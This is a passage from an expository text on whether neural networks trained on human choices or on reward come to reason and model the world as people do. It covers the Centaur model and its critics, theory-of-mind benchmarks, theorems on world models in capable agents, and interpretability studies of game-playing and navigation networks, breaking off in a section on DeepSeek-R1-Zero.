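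The most direct test would give an animal and a machine the same experience from birth. Justin Wood raised newborn chicks in chambers where they saw only one object, a virtual shape shown from a narrow range of angles, and the chicks could still recognise it from new angles. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained vision networks without reward on simulated views from inside such a chamber, and the networks could do this too. This kind of recognition may therefore need no special built-in knowledge. Nobody has run an equivalent test for intuitive psychology or planning.

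Even if training can supply the structure, a designer may want to build it in so that people can read what the agent has learned. EMPA's theory of a game is a list of rules, so a person can read it and find, for example, the rule that red squares are deadly. A network that has learned the same thing stores it in millions of numbers, which nobody can read that way.

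## Whether networks trained on human choices decide as people do

The most direct way to get human-like decisions is to train a network on records of what people chose. This uses gradient descent but no reward. The network assigns each option a probability, and training raises the probability of the option the person picked. Researchers can vary how much psychological theory they build into the network and see what difference it makes.

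### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Gambles suit this kind of research because the experimenter can state the odds and payoffs exactly. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. As in Allais's problem, expected utility theory can't explain both choices, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four.

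Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory allows both choices by assuming that people distort probabilities. For example, if people take the amounts at face value but treat 80% as 0.70, 25% as 0.30 and 20% as 0.26, they prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 (0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800). They also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040) to a 25% chance of 3,000 (0.30 × 3,000 = 900).

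In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained several networks to predict them. One network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any curve relating money to utility. Another followed prospect theory and learned a second curve for probabilities. A third could score a gamble by any rule that ignored the other gamble in the pair. The least constrained network took both gambles as input and could combine them in any way.

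With little data, the networks constrained by a theory predicted people's choices best. Less constrained networks caught up as the data grew, and the unconstrained network was the most accurate on the full dataset. Theory had substituted for data, much as convolution did in computer vision. The unconstrained network did better because it let the value of a gamble depend on the alternative, which the theories had left out. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that mixes two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depend on both gambles. This model predicted choices about as well as the unconstrained network, and people can interpret its curves.

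In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on the choices of Peterson's online participants were less accurate at predicting choices made in a laboratory. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory choices, probably because people answered less carefully online. A network with no theory of choice could not separate the effects of carelessness from those of preference.

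### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried the approach on a much wider range of decisions. They built their model, Centaur, by taking Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta had pre-trained on text, and training it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments they had transcribed into ordinary English. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people, in tasks that include gambles, memory tests, slot machines and the two-step game that Daw and colleagues used. Each transcript gives the instructions and then what the participant saw and did on every trial. Only the participant's responses counted towards the training error. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained an added set 0.15% as large, which took about five days on one graphics card.

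Centaur was not given a theory of choice, but it was trained on transcripts of experiments that psychologists designed. The transcripts describe little besides what those psychologists thought relevant, so the network never had to pick out which features of a situation matter to a decision, which people have to do outside a laboratory.

Binz and colleagues scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people chose. That average can be converted back into a typical probability. For example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two choices people made has a typical probability of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

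| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment, and Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. In the second test, players travelled by magic carpet in a game that appears in Psych-101 only with spaceships. Psych-101 also has no slot-machine tasks with exactly three options and no logical reasoning tasks. Centaur predicted people's answers in logical reasoning better than Llama did, but still gave most of them a low probability.

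Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person at a time, but here the models had to predict people whose data they hadn't been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people, but its input included everything a participant had done so far in the session, so it could adjust to that person's habits.

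Some outside experts were impressed. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that no earlier model could do so many kinds of task the way a human subject does. Other researchers have since tested whether the model does these tasks the way people do.

### Predictions without the task

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur did best, including one in which people learn which trees grow well in which garden. In one version, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text said. In the most extreme version, they kept only the list of keys the participant had pressed.

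Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. When given only the list of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a response or alternate.

The list of keys is their best evidence, because it contains no task to understand. The false instruction shows less than they suggest. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, and the transcript shows the participant pressing other keys despite supposedly being told to press only J. A sensible human forecaster would ignore the instruction too. Deleting the instructions also leaves much of the task in place, since the remaining text still includes, for instance, the fact that a participant who rejected a tree would have earned 50 points by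 planting it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it makes some use of the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with information about the task removed and, separately, with the history of choices removed. Centaur still beat the specialised models without the task information, but it did worse than them on some tasks without the history. Using the history is legitimate, because people do repeat their choices, and the habit process that Collins found in human learning strengthens whatever a person has just done, right or wrong. But the results mean that much of Centaur's lead comes from predicting how one key press follows another, rather than how people respond to the tasks themselves.

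The tests with new stories and new options don't settle the matter, because a person's habits would carry over to those too. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks can't refute the whole research programme but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings by the time it published.

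### Letting the model play by itself

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time from a record of what the person actually did before it. A very poor imitation of a person can do well at this. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The better machine becomes the worse one halfway through, and the player switches once, in round 55. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it were used to play the game, it would never switch machines.

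Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play by itself and fed its own choices back into the transcript. After the swap it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the bad machine to the end. Plain Llama adapted better, although it had been worse at predicting choices, which in this test came from a simulated learner rather than from people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had no training on this test, and it kept applying old rules and stopped following correct ones much more often than people do.

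Results on a third task, the horizon task, conflict with the original paper. People choose between two slot machines, knowing whether they have one free choice left or six. With six, they more often try the machine they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such difference in Centaur's choices, although Psych-101 includes this task. Binz and colleagues had reported from the same kind of simulation that Centaur explored much as people do and won about as much, averaging 54.1 points to people's 52.8. The teams used different measures, and similar average winnings can come from different patterns of choices. That probably explains only part of the conflict, since both teams were trying to measure exploration.

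Binz and colleagues also simulated the two-step game with Centaur. Some runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, in roughly the proportions found in people. So the free-running evidence is uneven, and a researcher who pilots an experiment on Centaur can't assume that people will produce the same result.

Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) write that simple changes to an experiment can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and give superhuman reaction times. Centaur can look back at the whole transcript, so it doesn't depend on a small working memory as people do.

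### The same choices by a different process

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity resembled brain activity, using scans of 94 people playing the two-step game. They recorded the activity inside Centaur at matching points in the game and fitted equations that predicted each brain region's activity from it. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than a conventional cognitive model. In a second dataset, from people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007, which wasn't statistically significant at any single layer of the network.

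Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think the correlation between Centaur and the brain scans reflects the task more than any shared mechanism. A player's brain has to register which screen appeared and whether it brought a reward, and Centaur needs the same information to predict the next choice. An equation fitted separately for each person and brain region would find a correlation even if the two used that information in entirely different ways.

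Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, discuss the "ascription fallacy", the general mistake of seeing a machine match human behaviour and concluding that the human explanation also applies to the machine. They tried to show that such a match is easy to achieve. Five ordinary language models, which were not trained on Psych-101 but could consult information about the two-step game, reached typical probabilities of 56% to 58%, against Centaur's 60%.

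That experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, and they warn against a strict comparison. When they removed the current round's reward from the information given to two of the models, the figures fell to 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing. They also criticize Centaur for failing to learn from feedback, because its parameters stay fixed during a game. But a network with fixed parameters can still learn through its changing activity, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed in the two-step game in 2018. Researchers would have to look inside Centaur to find out whether it does this.

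Orr and colleagues have a better reason to deny that Centaur is a theory of cognition: a theory rules some behavior out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, yet the method behind Centaur could fit data from creatures that did. Binz and colleagues can answer that the finished model doesn't fit all behavior equally well. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones only 35%. This shows that Centaur has learned something specific to people, but not what that is or why people are that way.

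Two players can make the same choices through different processes, and the difference matters most when conditions change. In the two-step game, one player might switch after a rare win because they have calculated where each choice leads, while another might be following a memorised rule. Their choices would be identical until someone announced that the odds had been reversed. The first player could then adjust immediately, but the second would keep following the rule.

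### Using a network to find what a theory misses

A network can help explain people's choices without being an explanation itself. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe people's strategy. The strategy it suggested was to pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. Written as a formula, this predicted choices better than the three strategies psychologists had proposed, but less well than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5.

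Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the formula's tie-break with a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, and the score fell to 71.7. The new formula predicts as well as Centaur and can be stated in one sentence. For this purpose, Centaur only has to pick out choices that a better theory could have predicted, whether or not it works like a mind.

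In *Predictive and Interpretable* (2023), Eckstein, Summerfield, Daw and colleagues used a task like the one in their 2026 study of memory, and again found that a standard RL model fell short of a general-purpose recurrent network. When the RL model played by itself, it didn't reproduce typical human patterns, such as how long people stay with one option, but the recurrent network did. The team then turned the RL model into the recurrent network step by step, replacing a formula with a small network or giving it more information, and checked how much each change helped.

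Because each network had one narrow job, Eckstein and colleagues could plot what it had learned. For options that people already valued highly, the learned update looked much like the textbook one, with bigger rewards raising the value more. Low-valued options stayed low whatever the reward. Updates also depended on how good the other options were, and a separate process influenced choices regardless of reward. The researchers acknowledge that the finding about low-valued options may be partly an illusion. Inattentive people would earn few rewards and respond little to them, so the network may have combined attentive and inattentive people into one curve.

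These hybrids need a theory to start from, because somebody has to decide which formula to replace and what information its replacement may use. But a psychologist can then see from the result which part of the theory was wrong, which isn't possible with a fully general network alone.

### Predicting people and choosing well

A perfect predictor of human choices would also predict human mistakes. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a chess network called Maia on games between amateurs, using a design based on AlphaZero's. At its best, Maia predicted about half of the moves that players of a given strength made. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, would be a better adviser than Maia, but it matched the amateurs' moves much less often because amateurs often don't play the best move.

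Mistakes are harder to identify in choices between gambles. Someone who takes a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 gives up 200 on average, which may be reasonable in exchange for certainty. Reversing that preference when both probabilities shrink by the same factor is harder to defend. A network trained to choose as people do would learn both the preference and its reversal, and its training data would not mark either as an error. Designers who want a machine to decide as well as people do at their best have to specify which choices are errors in some other way, such as a reward, a rule or a selection of better examples.

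### Mindreading

People predict one another partly by mindreading, which is usually tested with a story about a false belief. In one such story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Michal Kosinski (2024) gave language models 40 such tasks. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions of the story right, including controls in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds.

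Small changes can undo this kind of success. Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that when GPT-3.5 was given a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", it correctly said that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though the person could now see the popcorn. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Theory of Mind*, automated the search for stories that models get wrong. On some of the resulting sets, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Because the search was designed to find failures, these scores don't reflect typical performance, but they show that failures weren't hard to find. Training on such stories raised a model's score on an older test by 27 points.

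A model may also identify what a person believes but not use it to predict what they will do. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested models on stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the person didn't know about the problem, but it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time. When the researchers reminded it of its first answer and prompted it to think about what the person knew, it was right more than 90% of the time.

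The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and may no longer make the same mistakes, but the doubts about the tests remain. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a January workshop on mindreading in AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report that the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate benchmarks and ask whether an individual's ability generalises from one context to another. They also disagree with engineers' habit of treating every human bias as a flaw. In their view, biases in how people read one another save time and help build trust, and a machine without them might be more accurate but harder for people to understand.

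## Whether reward training produces a model of the world inside the agent

Much of the dispute over Centaur arose because accurate output doesn't reveal the process behind it. The same is true of an agent trained on reward, which may choose well because it contains a world model and can predict the results of its actions, or because training has strengthened many useful responses. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can do without internal models, because the world is its own best model and the robot can look at it. Researchers have since tried to prove what a capable agent must have learned, and have examined trained networks to see what they contain.

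### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, so it covers agents trained on reward without a built-in world model.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates, P̂, of all these probabilities.

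The agent receives a goal and acts on it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might be told to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault, and to do well it has to pick the option more likely to work.

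The failure rate δ (delta) measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, which will also fail sometimes through bad luck. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal of depth n or less, where n is more than 1. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability with a limited error:

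|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 and about 0.0105 at n = 5,001. Great depth can make up for a high failure rate. At n = 5,001, the error is at most about 0.032 even for an agent with a δ of 0.9, which might succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a capable agent that treats a one-in-a-hundred breakdown as impossible.

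### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the robot's choices. The observer tells the robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press.

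| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An ideal agent presses red when k is 2 or less and green when k is 3 or more. The observer divides the switching point by the number of pushes and gets 3/10, or 0.3. Each push counts as two sub-goals (reaching and pushing the door, then seeing the right result) and the button press counts as one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. More pushes would give a finer scale, so the observer could estimate P more exactly from deeper goals.

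A less capable agent makes the switching point less precise. If δ is 0.5, the agent may press the wrong button whenever that gives it at least half the best available chance of success. It could press green at k = 2, because 38% is more than half of 62%, or red at k = 3, because 35% is more than half of 65%. It still couldn't press the wrong button at k = 1 or k = 4, so the observer's estimate would be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

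Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals.

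But these agents already planned with an explicit world model built from their random steps. The experiment is a good test of whether an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices alone, but it is not evidence that a model-free agent would learn one.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

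Suppose a coffee machine has two buttons and the goal is to get coffee on the next press. If an optimal agent presses the left button, an observer learns that left is at least as good as right, but not how often either works. Left might work 90% of the time and right 80%, or both might work 1% of the time. The agent can choose perfectly by knowing only which button is better, whereas the choice between "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times" depends on how often the door opens.

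A short-sighted agent might have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. Examples include a system that learns only which video a user is most likely to click next, and an RL agent with a discount factor of 0, which ignores every reward after the next one. Whether reward training favours a world model therefore depends partly on how far ahead the agent must look to do well on the rewarded tasks.

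### Random choices and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random, but many trained agents meet neither condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state.

If the robot may choose at random, δ must be below 0.5. A robot that picked its button by tossing a coin would know nothing about the door, yet its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, because it would succeed half the time whatever the door did and no robot can do better than always succeeding. The guarantee is also looser for random choices. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error is at most about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

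The extension to hidden states is stranger, because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent has no time limit. A blindfolded robot could press a button and then wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times. It would do as well as any robot could without ever finding out whether the door had opened. It needs knowledge only to choose the button. Cifuentes points out that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for slowness. It would certainly be false in some environments if the goals were stated in terms of what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions.

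Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each goal offers only two specific sequences. For example, the robot can press green and need the door to open on the next push, or press red and need it to stay shut several times in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it stays shut three times in a row is 34%, and the chance for four times is 24%. An ideal agent therefore presses red when the red option requires the door to stay shut three times, and green when it requires four. Those two choices alone put P between about 0.28 and 0.32. As goals get deeper, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound guarantees.

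Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of test goals, which is more realistic than assuming it performs well on every goal. If the agent can see the whole state, its choices still reveal the approximate transition probabilities. If it can't, different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations, and behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the true one without further assumptions. This doesn't contradict Cifuentes's result, because the goals used there are defined directly in terms of the hidden states.

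Nayebi's agent does need memory. Suppose two floors of a hotel look identical, but the fire exit is on the left on one and on the right on the other. To predict where the exit will be, a robot must remember which floor it got out on. Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. A doctor may know how often patients recover with and without a drug, and still not know whether a patient who died after taking it would have lived without it. People rely on judgements like these when they assign blame.

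### What the theorems leave open

Some researchers treat the question as settled. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates the environments agents work in, cites the first theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and take this as a reason to build explicit models, as LeCun proposes.

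Richens and colleagues' theorem is about what an observer can recover from a policy, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent using the recovered model to plan. A robot with a table listing the correct button for every k would reveal the door's probability just as well as one that calculated which button to press. The four-sentence language raised the same difficulty, because a list and a rule gave identical answers. A table for one door could be quite short, since the proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition. A table for every possible goal would be far larger, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. A table therefore becomes less plausible as an agent's abilities widen, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

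Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for video generators, simulators and predictors of an environment's dynamics, and that some would say any action policy implicitly contains a world model. The theorem supports the claim that capable agents have a world model in this last, very broad sense. It doesn't establish that they have the kind that matters to a psychologist, which is a model the agent consults when it decides.

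The theorem also assumes a demanding level of competence and doesn't show that reward training can produce it. Suppose mistakes can't be undone and each sub-goal lowers the agent's chance of success by the same percentage. Keeping δ at 0.1 would then require a loss of no more than about 0.2% per sub-goal at a depth of 51, and about 0.002% at a depth of 5,001.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this worry is justified for agents that are less than optimal, never choose at random and use only the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which such an agent will exceed it. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose highest achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices reveal that transition's probability accurately, but if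 it does badly, its behaviour is compatible with incorrect models.

In a maze with 625 squares, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when tasked with writing on the paper. The test's practical drawback is that it needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, so somebody must already understand that part of the environment. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, this agent planned with an explicit model.

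The impossibility proof is less damaging than it seems, because Nayebi's version needs only good average performance. Even so, a designer can probably expect a capable agent to have accurate information only about the parts of its environment that its successes depend on. The agent may be badly wrong about the rest.

The theorems are also not a theory of the mind, because they concern the environment, which includes minds only where people are part of it. An office agent that needs a manager's approval might have to learn how often the manager agrees to each kind of request. It could learn this without inferring what the manager thinks or wants. The manager's beliefs are hidden from the agent, so Nayebi's warning about hidden mechanisms applies. The theorems assume that the probabilities never change, but the manager may learn from experience and begin to answer requests differently.

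### Plans inside a model-free agent

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure, only a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move.

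Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of the information they detected. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

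The routes also changed as the network computed, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

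A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's plan changed what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to remove the short route from its plan and add the start of the long one. When the plan was for the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Random alterations of similar size had this effect in only 28% to 34% of levels. When the plan was for a box, the alterations worked less often, making the agent push it along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

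This is good evidence that model-free reward training can produce something that works like a plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent replaced a bad plan with a better one. The network's design probably helped too, since its layers have the same grid layout as the board and its repeated rounds of computation suit a gradual search. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

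### Boards that a network never saw

Networks trained on other board games have learned to keep track of the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the type used for language models on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network learned to predict legal next moves, though it was never given the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could still read the contents of the squares from the network's activity, with an error rate below 2%. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

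At first only fairly complicated probes could read the board from the network well, which raised the suspicion that the probes were working out part of the board themselves. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple linear probes worked just as well if they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network had recorded the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Researchers had almost missed this simpler representation because they were looking for the categories people use.

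The Othello network learned from prediction rather than reward, so it is evidence about gradient descent in general. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a network more closely linked to reward, the one in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. As with AlphaGo Zero, some of this look-ahead may come from the searches used in training.

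Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for information that predicts the effects of actions. By that definition, a record of where the pieces are now is only part of a world model. The Sokoban and Leela results are more relevant because they concern the future.

### A map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against a learned world model comes from a network that gave good directions but seemed to have a very inaccurate internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks learned to predict the next turn from routes written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

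The researchers then had the networks generate many routes and reconstructed the street map those routes implied. The map bore little resemblance to Manhattan. The networks also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take frequent detours. In another test, two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations were therefore valid after both, but the networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent.

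Some of these failures might have come from poor planning. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the test so that it didn't require planning over longer distances than the training routes covered. It also reported that networks with more layers did substantially better.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's activity whether the taxi was there. For 99.4%, the network's internal pattern for the intersection correctly indicated every legal turn. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then gave the network a turn, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

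The network also used the map. When the researchers changed its recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, it could make the correct turn from there. A separate part of its activity worked as a compass pointing towards the destination. After they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The network had an accurate map but produced a very bad one, and Beckmann and colleagues traced the problem to how it keeps track of its position. It stores 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for a different one can become stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of test routes, mostly on long ones. Training routes typically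 began nine moves from the destination, while test routes typically began 32 moves away. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal turns.

The two-route test was also misleading. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network recorded the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes. It still failed the test on 94 pairs because the whole journey was unlike anything in training and it later stopped tracking its location correctly.

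An observer who looked only at the taxi network's choices would have missed its accurate map. Richens and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that planning errors could hide what an agent knows. Under their theorem, an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have information about its environment, but an agent that fails may have it too. Despite having an accurate map, the taxi network still chose turns onto streets that didn't exist, so finding a world model inside an agent isn't enough to establish that its decisions will be good.

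### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. But the forces it predicted fitted a nonsensical formula, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

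This test measures what a network relies on when it has to learn something new. As the taxi study showed, a network can contain accurate information and fail to use it, so the result doesn't prove that the network contained nothing like Newton's law. But the network may not have needed the law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. His description was accurate enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't cover how an apple falls.

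Nayebi's theorems imply the same limit for agents, because an agent has to distinguish situations only when the difference matters for its goals. The networks in these studies show signs of this limit. Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. Confusing them was often harmless, because a turn that was legal at one was usually legal at the other. Training had most clearly separated the intersections that, if confused, would have led to an illegal turn.

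## Whether reward creates reasoning or selects reasoning learned from people

Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them partly with reward, and they are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. This improvement supports the thesis that reward is enough, but only if the models' reasoning came mostly from reward. Developers first pre-train these models on human writing, so reward may mainly have taught them when to use methods they had already learned from people.

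### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe taking a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and training it by RLVR on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Developers often show a model worked solutions first, but Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

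Half of the reward was for a correct final answer, which a program checked, and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The model received a short instruction to think before answering, but the content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

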